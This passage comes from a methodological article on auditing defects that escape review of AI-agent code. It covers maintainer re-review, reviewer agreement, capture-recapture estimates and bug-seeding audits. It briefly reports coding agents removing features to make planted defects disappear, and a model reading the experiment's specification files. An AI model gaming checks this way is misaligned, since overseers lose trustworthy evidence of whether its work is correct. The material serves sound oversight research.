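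METR told the maintainers that some patches came from people, but didn't say which ones. Each patch went into a private copy of the project in its historical state. The projects' automated checks could not run there, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write any. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge.

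The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 golden patches (about 68%), although the projects had merged all of them. Most of the rejected patches were apparently close to mergeable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all the golden patches as at least 80% of the way there.

METR used the 68% as a baseline for the models. A model whose patches maintainers accepted on 34% of the tasks would score 50% (34/68), or half as well as the human patches. Test scores needed no adjustment, since every golden patch passes the tests. METR counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected. To check this shortcut, maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where a valid patch had failed.

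Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance score. Without the division, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on roughly 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on roughly 23%, or 33% after the division. Maintainers thus accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests.

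Neither gap measures how often test-passing code is defective, because many of the rejections were about style. Maintainers could give three reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed at its core function, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Only the first two make a change defective in the sense used here. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 did clearly worse on quality than the Anthropic models. Each rejection also had just one main reason, so a patch listed under poor quality could have had a bug as well. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking about each kind of fault separately.

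The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so nobody can tell whether pytest's gap reflects the project or one strict reviewer. METR checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they saw the same task again, and found no sign of either.

METR also notes that it studied only part of one benchmark, with a single set of tools around the models. The tasks were old, the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, which human contributors normally can. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of producing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which more capable models have since replaced.

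### Is it right to divide by the human baseline?

The division is reasonable as a comparison with merged human patches. It is harder to defend as an estimate of how many AI patches were truly good enough, because that assumes that every golden patch deserved acceptance, that maintainers reject good AI patches exactly as often as good human ones, and that they reject every bad patch.

Suppose 50 of 100 patches are good, and maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They would accept 39 patches, 34 good and five bad, which is close to METR's rate for AI patches that passed the tests. Dividing 39 by 0.68 gives an estimate of 57 good patches, but there are only 50.

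Some golden patches may contain bugs that the first reviewers missed, or may fall short of standards that have risen since. In that case, part of the 32% rejection rate reflects sound judgement, and dividing by 0.68 raises the models' scores too much. But METR also warns that maintainers may have recognized some golden patches from their projects' histories. If that made them more willing to accept those patches, the true baseline is lower than 68% and the adjustment is too small.

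The baseline is also imprecise because it rests on only 47 patches, and METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. A standard 95% confidence interval for 32 out of 47 is about 54% to 80%, and over that range the adjusted gap varies from about 15 to 29 points. A gap remains even at the low end, so METR's main finding holds, but the 24.2-point figure is less exact than it looks. Anyone who quotes it should also give the unadjusted 34.9.

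An audit of escaped defects should not copy the division in METR's study. Noise in that study mostly causes good patches to be rejected, so scaling the acceptance rate back up makes some sense. In a defect audit, most of the noise comes from false alarms about the many correct changes, which add to a small count of real defects. If experts in the invented example wrongly reported defects in 1% of the correct approved changes, they would add about 99 false defects to the 69 real ones, and division would not remove them. Human-written patches that someone has checked thoroughly are still useful as a control because they show how often the experts raise false alarms.

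### What METR's result means for approved code

METR asked whether maintainers would approve code that had passed tests, while an auditor asks whether approved code is correct. The answers can differ widely. In the invented example, reviewers approve 84.4% of correct changes (9,931 of 11,770), while 99.3% of approved changes are correct (9,931 of 10,000). Even if reviewers became so strict that they approved only half of the correct changes, the approved code might still be almost free of defects. METR's gap therefore can't be used to estimate the escaped-defect rate.

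METR's method also suits this kind of re-review, including its hidden sources, human-written controls and recorded reasons for rejection. Its finding that qualified maintainers rejected about a third of merged patches when reviewing them again also applies, so a single unexplained rejection is weak evidence that the first approval was wrong. The reports of broken functions are more relevant because they suggest that experts can catch defects that tests miss, but METR did not require a failing test for each report, so some may be mistaken.

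### Rereading the review record

Peralta and colleagues also re-examined finished reviews, but they read the records and did not retest the code. They sampled 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests from 9,799 agent pull requests with human comments. Two annotators independently classified each pull request using its comments, check results and later commits, then discussed any disagreements.

Peralta and colleagues attributed only 35.7% of the rejections to a clear failure by the agent, meaning that checks or tests had failed or a reviewer had written that the change did not work. The share was 24.2% for Devin and 47.8% for OpenAI's Codex, the two agents with the most rejections in the sample. The researchers think differences between projects explain part of this gap.

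These figures show why pull requests failed to merge, not whether the code worked. A pull request rejected as a duplicate can also be defective, and a reviewer who says that a change does not work can be wrong. An auditor therefore cannot assume that rejected changes are defective, and the experts have to review them afresh like the rest of the sample.

The merged half of the sample gives even less information about correctness. In 79.1% of the merged pull requests, the annotators found no revision after feedback and no commits by a reviewer. The record looks the same whether the agent got the code right at the first attempt or the reviewer missed an error.

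### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Peralta and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90 for their classification of rejections. Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. The correction for chance is needed because two reviewers who call almost everything correct will agree most of the time, even if they choose the few exceptions at random.

Suppose that experts A and B re-review 200 of the 2,000 rejected changes in the invented example, and that they prove every defect they report. The sample is drawn from rejected changes because 8% of them are defective, so it would contain about 16 defective changes, while a sample of 200 approved changes would contain only one or two.

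| Invented example | B: defective | B: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: defective | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| A: correct | 2 | 186 | 188 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

The experts agree on 192 of the 200 changes, or 96%. A calls 6% of the changes defective and B calls 4% defective. If they picked at random at those rates, both would say "defective" for 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.24% of changes, and both would say "correct" for 0.94 × 0.96 = 90.24%. Chance agreement is thus 90.48%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

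kappa = (0.96 − 0.9048) ÷ (1 − 0.9048) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa can be lower than raw agreement. The raters in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* agreed on 94% of verdicts, but their kappa was 0.72. *VeeReview* set a minimum kappa of 0.61 in advance, but its raters reached only 0.154.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports kappas of 0.57 and 0.62 for judgements of patch quality on which raters agreed 81% and 86% of the time. It attributes the low kappas to one answer being much more common than the other, not to real disagreement. This explanation is only partly reassuring for a defect audit, where the rare answer matters most. A and B agreed on 96% of all changes, but on only six of the 14 that at least one of them called defective. An auditor should publish all four counts from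 the table, because neither the 96% agreement nor the kappa of 0.58 shows how often the reviewers disagreed about defects.

A high kappa also does not mean that the reviewers are right, because two experts who overlook the same defect still count as agreeing. The kappa of 0.90 in the study by Peralta and colleagues shows that the annotators read the records alike, but it does not show whether the code worked.

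### Estimating the defects that both experts missed

The overlap between the defects two experts find can also give an estimate of how many defects both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

In the example, A found 12 defective changes and B found eight, with six in common. B therefore found half of the changes that A had found. If A's finds are typical of all the defective changes, B also found about half of the total, so the total is about 16. In general, if two reviewers find n1 and n2 defects with m in common, then m ÷ n1 should be close to n2 ÷ total, which gives:

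total ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ m = 12 × 8 ÷ 6 = 16

A and B found 14 different defective changes between them, and the estimated total is 16, which suggests they missed two. With counts this small, luck can change the estimate a lot. One fewer change in common would raise the total to 19, and one more would lower it to 14. Unproven claims also distort the estimate. If A and B had each reported two false defects that the other did not, the formula would give 14 × 10 ÷ 6, or about 23.

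The formula works only if the defects one expert finds are no more likely than the others to be found by the second expert. In practice, some defects are hard for everyone to find. Suppose that four of the 16 defective changes fail only under an unusual time-zone setting that neither expert thinks to try. Of the remaining 12, A finds nine and B finds eight, with six in common. The estimate is now 9 × 8 ÷ 6 = 12. The experts have found 11 different defective changes, so they appear to have missed one. They have actually missed five, including the four that the formula cannot count because neither expert could find them.

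El-Emam and Laitenberger measured this effect in a simulation with 30 defects and two equally able inspectors. Each inspector found an easy defect 72% of the time and a hard one 8% of the time. The median estimate of the total number of defects was 3% too low when all the defects were easy, 30% too low when 10 were hard, and 57% too low when 20 were hard.

Capture-recapture estimates of the number of defects are more accurate with more inspectors. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several versions of the method on inspections by software professionals at NASA, comparing the estimates with the known number of defects for every possible group of inspectors. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and most estimates were too low. With three, even one of the better versions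 had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five, the best versions, which allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, had a median error of between 5% and 16%. The inspectors were reading requirements documents instead of code, so these percentages may not carry over, but code surely also contains defects that are hard for everyone to find.

El-Emam and Laitenberger found that an estimate from two inspectors was often good enough to decide whether a document needed another inspection, and that using it was better than never reinspecting. They recommend Chapman's version, (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1, which still works when the reviewers have no finds in common. For A and B, it gives 15.7. In an audit with two experts, the estimate is best used as a sign that more defects probably remain, not as a number to add to the escaped-defect rate. Planting defects is a more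 direct way to learn how many the experts miss.

An auditor can also reduce the chance that both experts will miss the same defects. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports that files shown later in a pull request receive fewer comments, and that a file's position affects whether reviewers find its defects. Two experts who read the files in the same order will therefore tend to miss defects in the same places. Giving each expert a different order takes almost no effort. Choosing experts with different backgrounds, such as one who knows the project and one who specializes in security, should also help.

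## Planting known bugs to find the share reviewers miss

In a seeded-bug audit, the auditor plants a known number of bugs, so the share that reviewers approve directly estimates the miss rate. With hidden tests and expert re-review, the auditor can count only the defects that someone finds.

The idea of planting bugs comes from radar monitoring. Operators of SAGE, a Cold War air-defence system in the United States, spent hours watching for aircraft that rarely appeared, so the system displayed artificial ones to keep the operators alert and to measure how many they noticed. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg proposed doing the same with bugs, mainly to train and motivate programmers. Harlan Mills of IBM then used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remained in a program. The same method can estimate how many real bugs reviewers miss.

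### Running the audit

The auditor first lists the types of defect the agent produces, drawing on earlier test failures, re-reviews and incidents, and decides how many of each to plant. The mix matters because some types are much easier to find than others. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests on copies of ten open-source projects and had coding agents review and repair them. When the defect was visible in the code, such as a call to a function by its old name after it had been renamed, each of three models repaired it in at least 14 of 15 attempts. When the defect broke one of the project's architecture rules, such as a ban on data-handling code importing web code, the models repaired it in between 5 and 19 of 45 attempts. Wynter's company sells a checking tool that the study also evaluates, but these figures come from agents working without it.

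Each seeded change should contain one planted defect but otherwise look like the agent's normal work, with a real task and the usual kind of description. It should also pass the project's automated checks, because a failed check would alert reviewers to the bug.

Before planting a defect, the auditor writes down how to tell that it is present and what a reviewer must do to count as having caught it. Wynter wrote a small test for each defect before opening the pull request, then confirmed that the test detected the defect in the changed code and not in the original. Defining what counts as a catch needs as much care, because an auditor who decides afterwards may be tempted to give credit to a reviewer who wrote "this part looks fragile" and approved the change.

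For each seeded change, it is best to record both whether the reviewer approved it and whether they named the planted defect. The miss rate depends only on the approval. But a reviewer who rejects a change over a badly named variable has stopped the bug by luck, and may well approve the change once someone fixes the name.

Wynter's results show that checking only whether the defects are gone can overstate success. In 44 of 125 attempts, the largest model working alone got rid of the defects by removing part of the new feature, usually by deleting a file. Such a check would have counted all 44 as successes. Wynter also had to add rules for emptied files and undone renames after looking at some of the outcomes, and rescoring every attempt under the new rules changed nine verdicts. An auditor who has to amend a rule should also rescore every attempt and report the change.

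The audit also needs clean controls, which are correct changes that the auditor prepares and submits in the same way. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The auditor should test the controls thoroughly beforehand, since an unnoticed bug in one would make a correct rejection look like a false alarm.

The seeded changes and controls then go through normal review, a few at a time. The best model for this is a medical study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the regular work of a Boston hospital's screening service. They gave each case a fictitious name and matching records, and blocked it from official interpretation. None of the radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case.

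In a software project, the equivalent block must keep approved seeded changes from reaching users. A rule on the server can refuse to merge any change on the auditor's list, even if reviewers approve it, and a second person can regularly check the main code for seeded bugs. The auditor should test the block with a harmless change first, especially if the project merges code automatically after approval. The auditor must keep the list outside the project, where neither reviewers nor agents can read it. If the company trains its agent on approvals, it must leave the seeded changes out of the training data, or it will reward the agent for the planted bugs.

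### Consent and debriefing

Reviewers should agree to the audit before it starts. The auditor can tell them that some changes over the coming months will contain planted bugs, without saying which ones or how many. All 14 radiologists in the mammography study gave written consent, so asking permission need not reveal which cases were inserted. The announcement may still make reviewers more careful for a while, but the auditor can reduce this effect by waiting several weeks before planting the first bug. The maintainers of an open-source project need to agree too, since they would otherwise be unknowingly giving their time to an experiment.

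The agreement should also rule out using the results to judge individuals. With 40 seeded bugs and ten reviewers, each person would see about four, which is far too few to rank anyone. Reviewers who feared for their jobs might start rejecting anything doubtful, and the audit would then no longer measure how they normally review.

Deciding when to tell reviewers about the planted bugs is harder. Evans and colleagues told a radiologist that a case had been planted only if the radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report. A software team can immediately tell a reviewer who catches a seeded bug that it was planted, so that nobody wastes time repairing it, and wait until the end of the audit to tell those who missed one. Everyone should then see the bugs, the overall result and the reasons for the audit. Sharing the full results earlier could change later reviews.

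### From seeded misses to real ones

Suppose the auditor in the invented example plants 40 bugs, one in each of 40 otherwise correct changes, and reviewers approve 12 of those changes. The estimated miss rate is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. With so few bugs, luck has a large effect on the estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 45%.

The auditor can use this rate to estimate how many real defects got through. In the example, reviewers rejected 161 changes with real defects. If they catch real defects as often as seeded ones, those 161 are 70% of all the real defects. The total is then 161 ÷ 0.70 = 230, and reviewers missed 69. The same calculation in one step is:

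missed real defects ≈ real defects caught × seeded bugs missed ÷ seeded bugs caught = 161 × 12 ÷ 28 = 69

Replacing 30% with the two ends of the confidence interval gives estimates of about 36 and 134 missed defects, so the escaped-defect rate among the 10,000 approved changes could be anywhere from 0.36% to 1.34%. An auditor can narrow this wide range by planting more bugs, whereas auditing approved changes means waiting for rare errors to turn up.

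The formula resembles the estimate from the overlap between two reviewers, with the seeded bugs as the marked animals. Seeding has an advantage because the auditor can plant bugs that every reviewer is likely to miss, and these still count in the total.

The 161 has to be a count of real defects, not of rejections. An auditor who put all 2,000 rejected changes into the formula would get 857 missed defects instead of 69. To get that count, someone has to re-review the rejected changes, probably only a sample of them. If experts found 16 defective changes among 200, the best estimate for all 2,000 would be 160, but the 95% interval would run from about 100 to 250. The range of 36 to 134 leaves out this uncertainty.

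The calculation also assumes that seeded and real defects are equally hard to find, and a larger sample can't correct the error if they aren't. In the invented example, reviewers actually missed 69 real defects. If the auditor had planted easier bugs and reviewers had missed only four of the 40, the formula would have given about 18. If the planted bugs had been harder and reviewers had missed 24, it would have given about 240.

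Estimating each type of defect separately makes the assumption easier to defend. In a second hypothetical audit, the auditor plants 20 boundary errors, of which reviewers miss two, and 20 missing requirements, of which they miss ten. The reviewers also catch 60 real boundary errors and 100 real missing requirements. The formula gives about seven missed boundary errors and 100 missed requirements, or 107 in all. Combining the two types would give about 69, because it would treat missing requirements as easier to catch than they are.

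Showing the same bug to several reviewers adds less information than planting several different bugs. Wynter ran each pull request five times per model. Working alone, the largest model made a repair that compiled and kept the feature in 45% of attempts. The interval around that figure is 36% to 54% if the 125 attempts are treated as independent, but 28% to 62% after allowing for repeated attempts on each pull request.

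### Which bugs to plant

The main sources of seeded bugs distort the miss rate in different ways.

| Source | Example | Likely effect on the measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical edits | Change `<=` to `<` | Too low if the agent's real errors are less obvious |
| Reversed historical fixes | Restore a time-zone bug that the team fixed last year | Too low if reviewers remember the fix, but possibly too high otherwise |
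| Model-written bugs | Ask a model for a plausible but wrong version | Could go either way, depending on the model and the instructions |
| Agent errors that passed review | Resubmit a defective change that a reviewer once approved | Too high, because easy errors seldom pass |

A tool can easily make thousands of mechanical edits, but these mostly resemble small slips, which were rare among the wrong patches that *SWE-ABS* classified.

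Undoing an old fix restores a bug that really occurred. But reviewers may remember the bug or find its fix in the project's history. A person also probably wrote the bug, and people's mistakes may differ from an agent's.

A model can write larger and more varied mistakes, such as a fix that handles only one of two cases. The auditor still has to confirm with a failing test that each mistake is a defect. If a model also reviews the code, a different model should write the bugs, since a model may be unusually good or bad at noticing its own kind of mistake.

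Agent errors that once passed review are real, but planting them overstates the miss rate because hard-to-spot defects are overrepresented among them. Suppose half of an agent's defects are easy to spot and reviewers miss 10% of them, while the other half are hard and reviewers miss 50%. The overall miss rate is 30%. But five in six of the missed defects are hard, so if the auditor planted the missed defects again, reviewers would miss about 43% of them. In the main invented example, using 43% instead of 30% would raise the estimate of missed defects from 69 to 123.

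Planting errors that reviewers once caught creates the opposite bias. Under the same assumptions, reviewers would miss only about 24% of them, and the estimate would be 52.

A fairer source of bugs is a random sample of all the agent's submissions, which the auditor tests regardless of the reviewers' verdicts. Defective changes are rare, so this takes a lot of testing. An auditor who can't do that much testing could plant bugs from several sources and publish the miss rate for each. If the rates are close, the choice of source probably matters little. If they differ widely, the auditor should report the spread instead of an average.

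### Experiments with model reviewers

Companies and researchers have for several years planted bugs to train and test AI reviewers. In 2024, OpenAI had people insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and used the results to train a model that wrote critiques of code. More recent experiments test how well general-purpose models review code. The miss rates in these experiments are for models and can't be used as the miss rate of human reviewers.

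The most detailed results come from a system that writes its own tools for analysing X-ray observations of black holes. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, Zhou (2026) planted 65 defects in the system's code and prepared 69 clean controls. The defects included invented data, sign errors, tests that checked nothing and missing files. Automatic checks stopped 18, and the other 47 reached the reviewer.

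Eight models took turns as the reviewer. They caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects (miss rates of 34% to 2%). They also rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 controls. The model that caught 46 defects rejected 40 controls, or 58%. Zhou chose it for the system anyway because a false rejection there only leads to another attempt and another review. A team whose engineers have to deal with each rejection might reasonably choose a reviewer that misses more defects but rejects fewer controls.

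Some of those false rejections may have been correct, because the controls had no planted defect but could still have other flaws. Three OpenAI models accounted for 113 of the false rejections, and in every case the model judged the control's tests inadequate. Zhou found that most of these objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or the code.

Zhou also checked why the models rejected the defective changes. In 295 of 308 rejections, the model's stated reason was the planted defect, so the high catch rates don't come from models objecting to everything and being right by accident. However, another AI model did the checking. Also, 11 of the 65 defects were errors that the system's reviewer had already objected to in earlier work. Reviewers may catch such errors more easily than others, so the catch rates may be somewhat too high.

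A model's verdict can also change from one run to the next. The chosen reviewer missed only one defect, a change whose tests checked nothing. When Zhou repeated the experiment with some automatic checks turned off, the same reviewer rejected that change both times. An audit of a model reviewer should therefore submit each seeded change several times and report how often the verdict varies.

Defects that depend on specialist knowledge are a different problem from textbook mistakes. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several short functions and asked models to review each function five times without a specification. The first set contained textbook mistakes, including an off-by-one error in a pagination function, and Claude caught all of them in every run. A pagination bug like the one in the section on hidden tests would therefore be a poor choice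 of planted bug for measuring what a capable model misses.

The code in the second set was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude caught three of the five bugs in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never caught the fifth, in which a function interpolated interest rates linearly, although the bond market's convention is to interpolate their logarithms. Each time, Claude objected to an assumption about sorting and said the calculation was correct.

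Zietsman then gave five more such bugs to four reviewing tools, and each tool did 25 reviews. Google's Gemini caught the bug in 20 reviews, Claude and OpenAI's Codex in 15 each, and Amazon Q in seven. One bug violated a medical coding rule about which diagnosis may come first, and no tool ever caught it. Another swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, while all five of Claude's reviews described the swapped figures as the official ones.

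These experiments are small, and newer models have replaced those that Zietsman tested, so the pattern matters more than the scores. A model reviewer can find every ordinary coding mistake and still approve code that breaks a rule it was never given. An audit that plants only general programming errors would not reveal this weakness, and many companies have internal rules that no public model was trained on.

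Zietsman's experiments also show how easily unintended clues can reveal a planted bug. In the first run of the second set, comments in the code stated the correct convention, so the models only had to compare the code with its comments. In the third set, Gemini at first read the experiment's specification files from the computer it was running on. An unused import in another function also hinted at one bug, and when Zietsman removed it, Amazon Q's catch rate for that bug fell from five out of five to two out of five. Human reviewers could find similar clues in an unusual commit time or a leftover comment.

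### An experiment with people overseeing an agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice defects planted in an agent's work. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the project's checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

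The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect. In 43 of them (61%), the participant finished with the defect still in the code. In four of those 43, the participant had noticed the defect but failed to fix it, so the defect went unnoticed in 39 of the 71 tasks (55%).

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 their extra checks were only general, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its work. In another five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one.

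One task was to calculate a customer's running balance, and the planted bug made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the bug, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 of the 71 tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the planted bug, but in five of those they did not realize what it meant.

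Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left it in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't show that making people spend longer would help, since finding and fixing a bug also takes time.

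The share of participants who fixed the silent defect ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. This is strong evidence against relying on one overall miss rate, because a different choice of tasks could have put the average almost anywhere in that range. Fix rates also rose with experience, from 17% of silent defects for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

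The 61% should not go into the formula for a company's approved changes. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, few rated themselves as advanced, and they were completing tasks instead of reviewing pull requests for a project they knew. Several said the tasks felt unimportant. On the other hand, two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a reviewer whose agent is right 98% of the time. The result fits with Kaufman's finding that programmers are overconfident when they judge AI-generated assertions.

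Feedback may have made participants more careful. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Practice could explain some of this improvement. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six participants, so the difference only weakly suggests that people quickly become less careful after a correct result. If this also happens in code review, reviewers would be more likely to miss a rare bad change after a long run of good agent code.

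### How rarity affects what people find

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly with pictures. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched for objects in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. They missed 16% when 10% of the images contained a target, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. In a similar experiment that Wolfe described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, volunteers looking for guns and knives in luggage X-rays missed about 20% when half the bags held a weapon and about 40% when 2% did.

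The mammography study tested whether the same thing happens to experts at work. The inserted cases raised the share of women with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 inserted cancers, or 30%. Months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, which took about three hours, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so at least those seven were clearly visible to a radiologist expecting to find cancer.

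The two settings differed in more than rarity, which weakens the comparison. The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment and that no patient depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the effects of other differences, such as interruptions or the pace of work.

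Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that after many images without a target, people give up searching too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often see the target but have already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They had 20 people search for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer. People who couldn't correct their answers missed 10% of the targets when half the images had one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could missed 4% and 10%, respectively, and the effect of rarity in their group was not statistically significant.

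We probably can't infer much about code review from this result. People in the experiment took less than three seconds per image, while Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They doubted that hasty key presses explained missed cancers, and cited a laboratory study that had found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy. The mammography results came six years later and suggest that experts who search slowly can also miss more when targets are rare.

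Another explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. If so, they should also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but this difference could be due to chance.

An auditor would respond differently to each cause of missed bugs. Reviewers who approve too quickly out of habit would benefit from a chance to withdraw their approval before the merge. Those who stop looking too early need more time or a checklist. Those who demand too much evidence before reporting a bug would catch more if they were more suspicious, but they would also reject more correct code.

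In all of these experiments, people searched images. A code reviewer has to work out what a program does, and a bug may not look like anything in particular. The effect could therefore be much larger or smaller in code review, so the radiology figures should not serve as a correction factor. The experiments are still a good reason to keep seeded bugs rare.

A small audit keeps defects rare. In the invented example, adding 40 seeded changes and 40 controls raises the share of defective changes from 1.9% to 2.2%, which reviewers are unlikely to notice. Adding 400 of each would raise it to almost 5%, giving a more precise estimate under less realistic conditions. Spreading the larger audit over more months avoids this trade-off.

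The worst design would be to hand reviewers all 80 changes in one session. If the effect were as large as in mammography, they might miss only 12% of the seeded bugs in that session, compared with 30% in daily work. The formula would then give 22 missed defects instead of 69, and the team would think its reviews miss about a third as many defects as they actually do.

The rarity of defects should matter less to a model that reviews each change without memory of earlier ones, because a run of good changes can't influence its later reviews. Rarity could still affect the model if its instructions mention how often defects occur or if it has access to the results of past reviews.

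### When planted bugs improve the reviews

Seeding can also improve the reviews it is meant to measure, which is partly why airports use it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes adding pictures of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. The added images let screeners see threats more often, give them feedback that real threats almost never provide, and help measure their performance.

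Laboratory evidence suggests that planting targets mainly helps people find others of the same kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images. Adding extra images that contained a T, and giving feedback after each one, helped people find more of the Ts in the ordinary images. When people had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra images. Eye tracking showed that people's attention went more often to items resembling the letter they had seen most, although they did not inspect more items.

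If code reviewers respond in the same way, repeatedly planting boundary errors would teach them to look for boundary errors. The measured miss rate would fall, but the miss rate for incomplete fixes might not change. An auditor can guard against this by varying the types of bug over time and withholding feedback until the audit ends.

Seeding may also increase false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Those bursts also made people report more targets that weren't there. The extra images in the experiments by Becker and colleagues did not increase false alarms when people searched for a single letter. A team that wants to improve its reviews should compare seeding with adding another reviewer, since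 *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into breast screening did not lead to more detected cancers than having two people read each scan.

The auditor can check for such effects by comparing how reviewers handle ordinary changes before and during the audit. If reviewers spend longer on these changes, write more comments or reject more of them during the audit, the planted bugs have probably changed their behaviour, and the measured miss rate applies to audited reviews rather than the team's usual ones. Finding no difference is reassuring but does not prove that reviewers were equally attentive in both periods. A team could also keep planting a few bugs indefinitely, so that reviewing under audit becomes its usual practice.

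## Following approved code through reverts, fixes and defect reports

Once merged code is in use, people discover some of its defects. They may report a bug, fix it in a later change or revert the original change. The project's records already contain these events, so an auditor can count them without writing tests, recruiting experts or planting bugs. However, the count includes a defect only if someone notices it, acts on it and leaves a record linking it to the change that introduced it.

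### From a merge to a linked defect

Before looking at any results, the auditor chooses an observation window, such as 90 days after each merge, so that every change is tracked for the same length of time. Thirty days may be enough to catch code that breaks something immediately, but catching an error in a year-end report takes much longer.

The auditor then collects the later events and links each one to the change that caused it. Reverts are the easiest to link because Git, by default, writes the identifier of the undone commit into the revert's message. A developer who undoes a change by hand may leave no such note. Follow-up fixes seldom name the change they correct, so the auditor starts by listing candidates, which are later changes to the same files that are described as fixes.

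Defect reports come from bug trackers, support tickets and incident records. They describe a symptom but rarely identify the change that caused it. If an engineer can turn the symptom into a failing test, a binary search through the project's history will find the version where the test first fails. Each run halves the remaining range, so about ten runs are enough for 1,000 merges.

Someone has to check a sample of the links by hand, because labels are unreliable. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". The commit only restyled Devin's code, but a keyword search counted it as a defect repair. Across the paper's data, keyword rules labelled 584 commits as defect repairs that three language models unanimously put in another category. The reverse happened with 57 commits.

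Two engineers who do not know who wrote the original change should judge whether the later change corrects a defect in it. This shows how many links are false. To find out how many are missing, the engineers can trace a sample of known defects from the bug tracker to their origins by hand and check whether the linking rule found the same changes.

The last step is to repeat all of this for human-written changes in the same repositories and the same months. Projects differ greatly in how often people modify recent code, so comparing changes from different projects can easily give the wrong answer. In the data that Rahman and colleagues studied, later commits modified 51.7% of Devin's pull requests within 30 days and 46.0% of the human ones. But in the 31 repositories that had both kinds, later commits modified a smaller share of Devin's pull requests than of the human ones.

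### How many defects the count misses

In the invented example, suppose that 40% of the 69 defects among the 10,000 approved changes surface within the window, and the auditor links 75% of those to the right change:

69 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 20.7

The auditor counts about 21 defects and reports a rate of 0.21%, but the true rate is 0.69%. About 41 defects have not surfaced, and another seven have surfaced but nobody has traced them to the changes that caused them.

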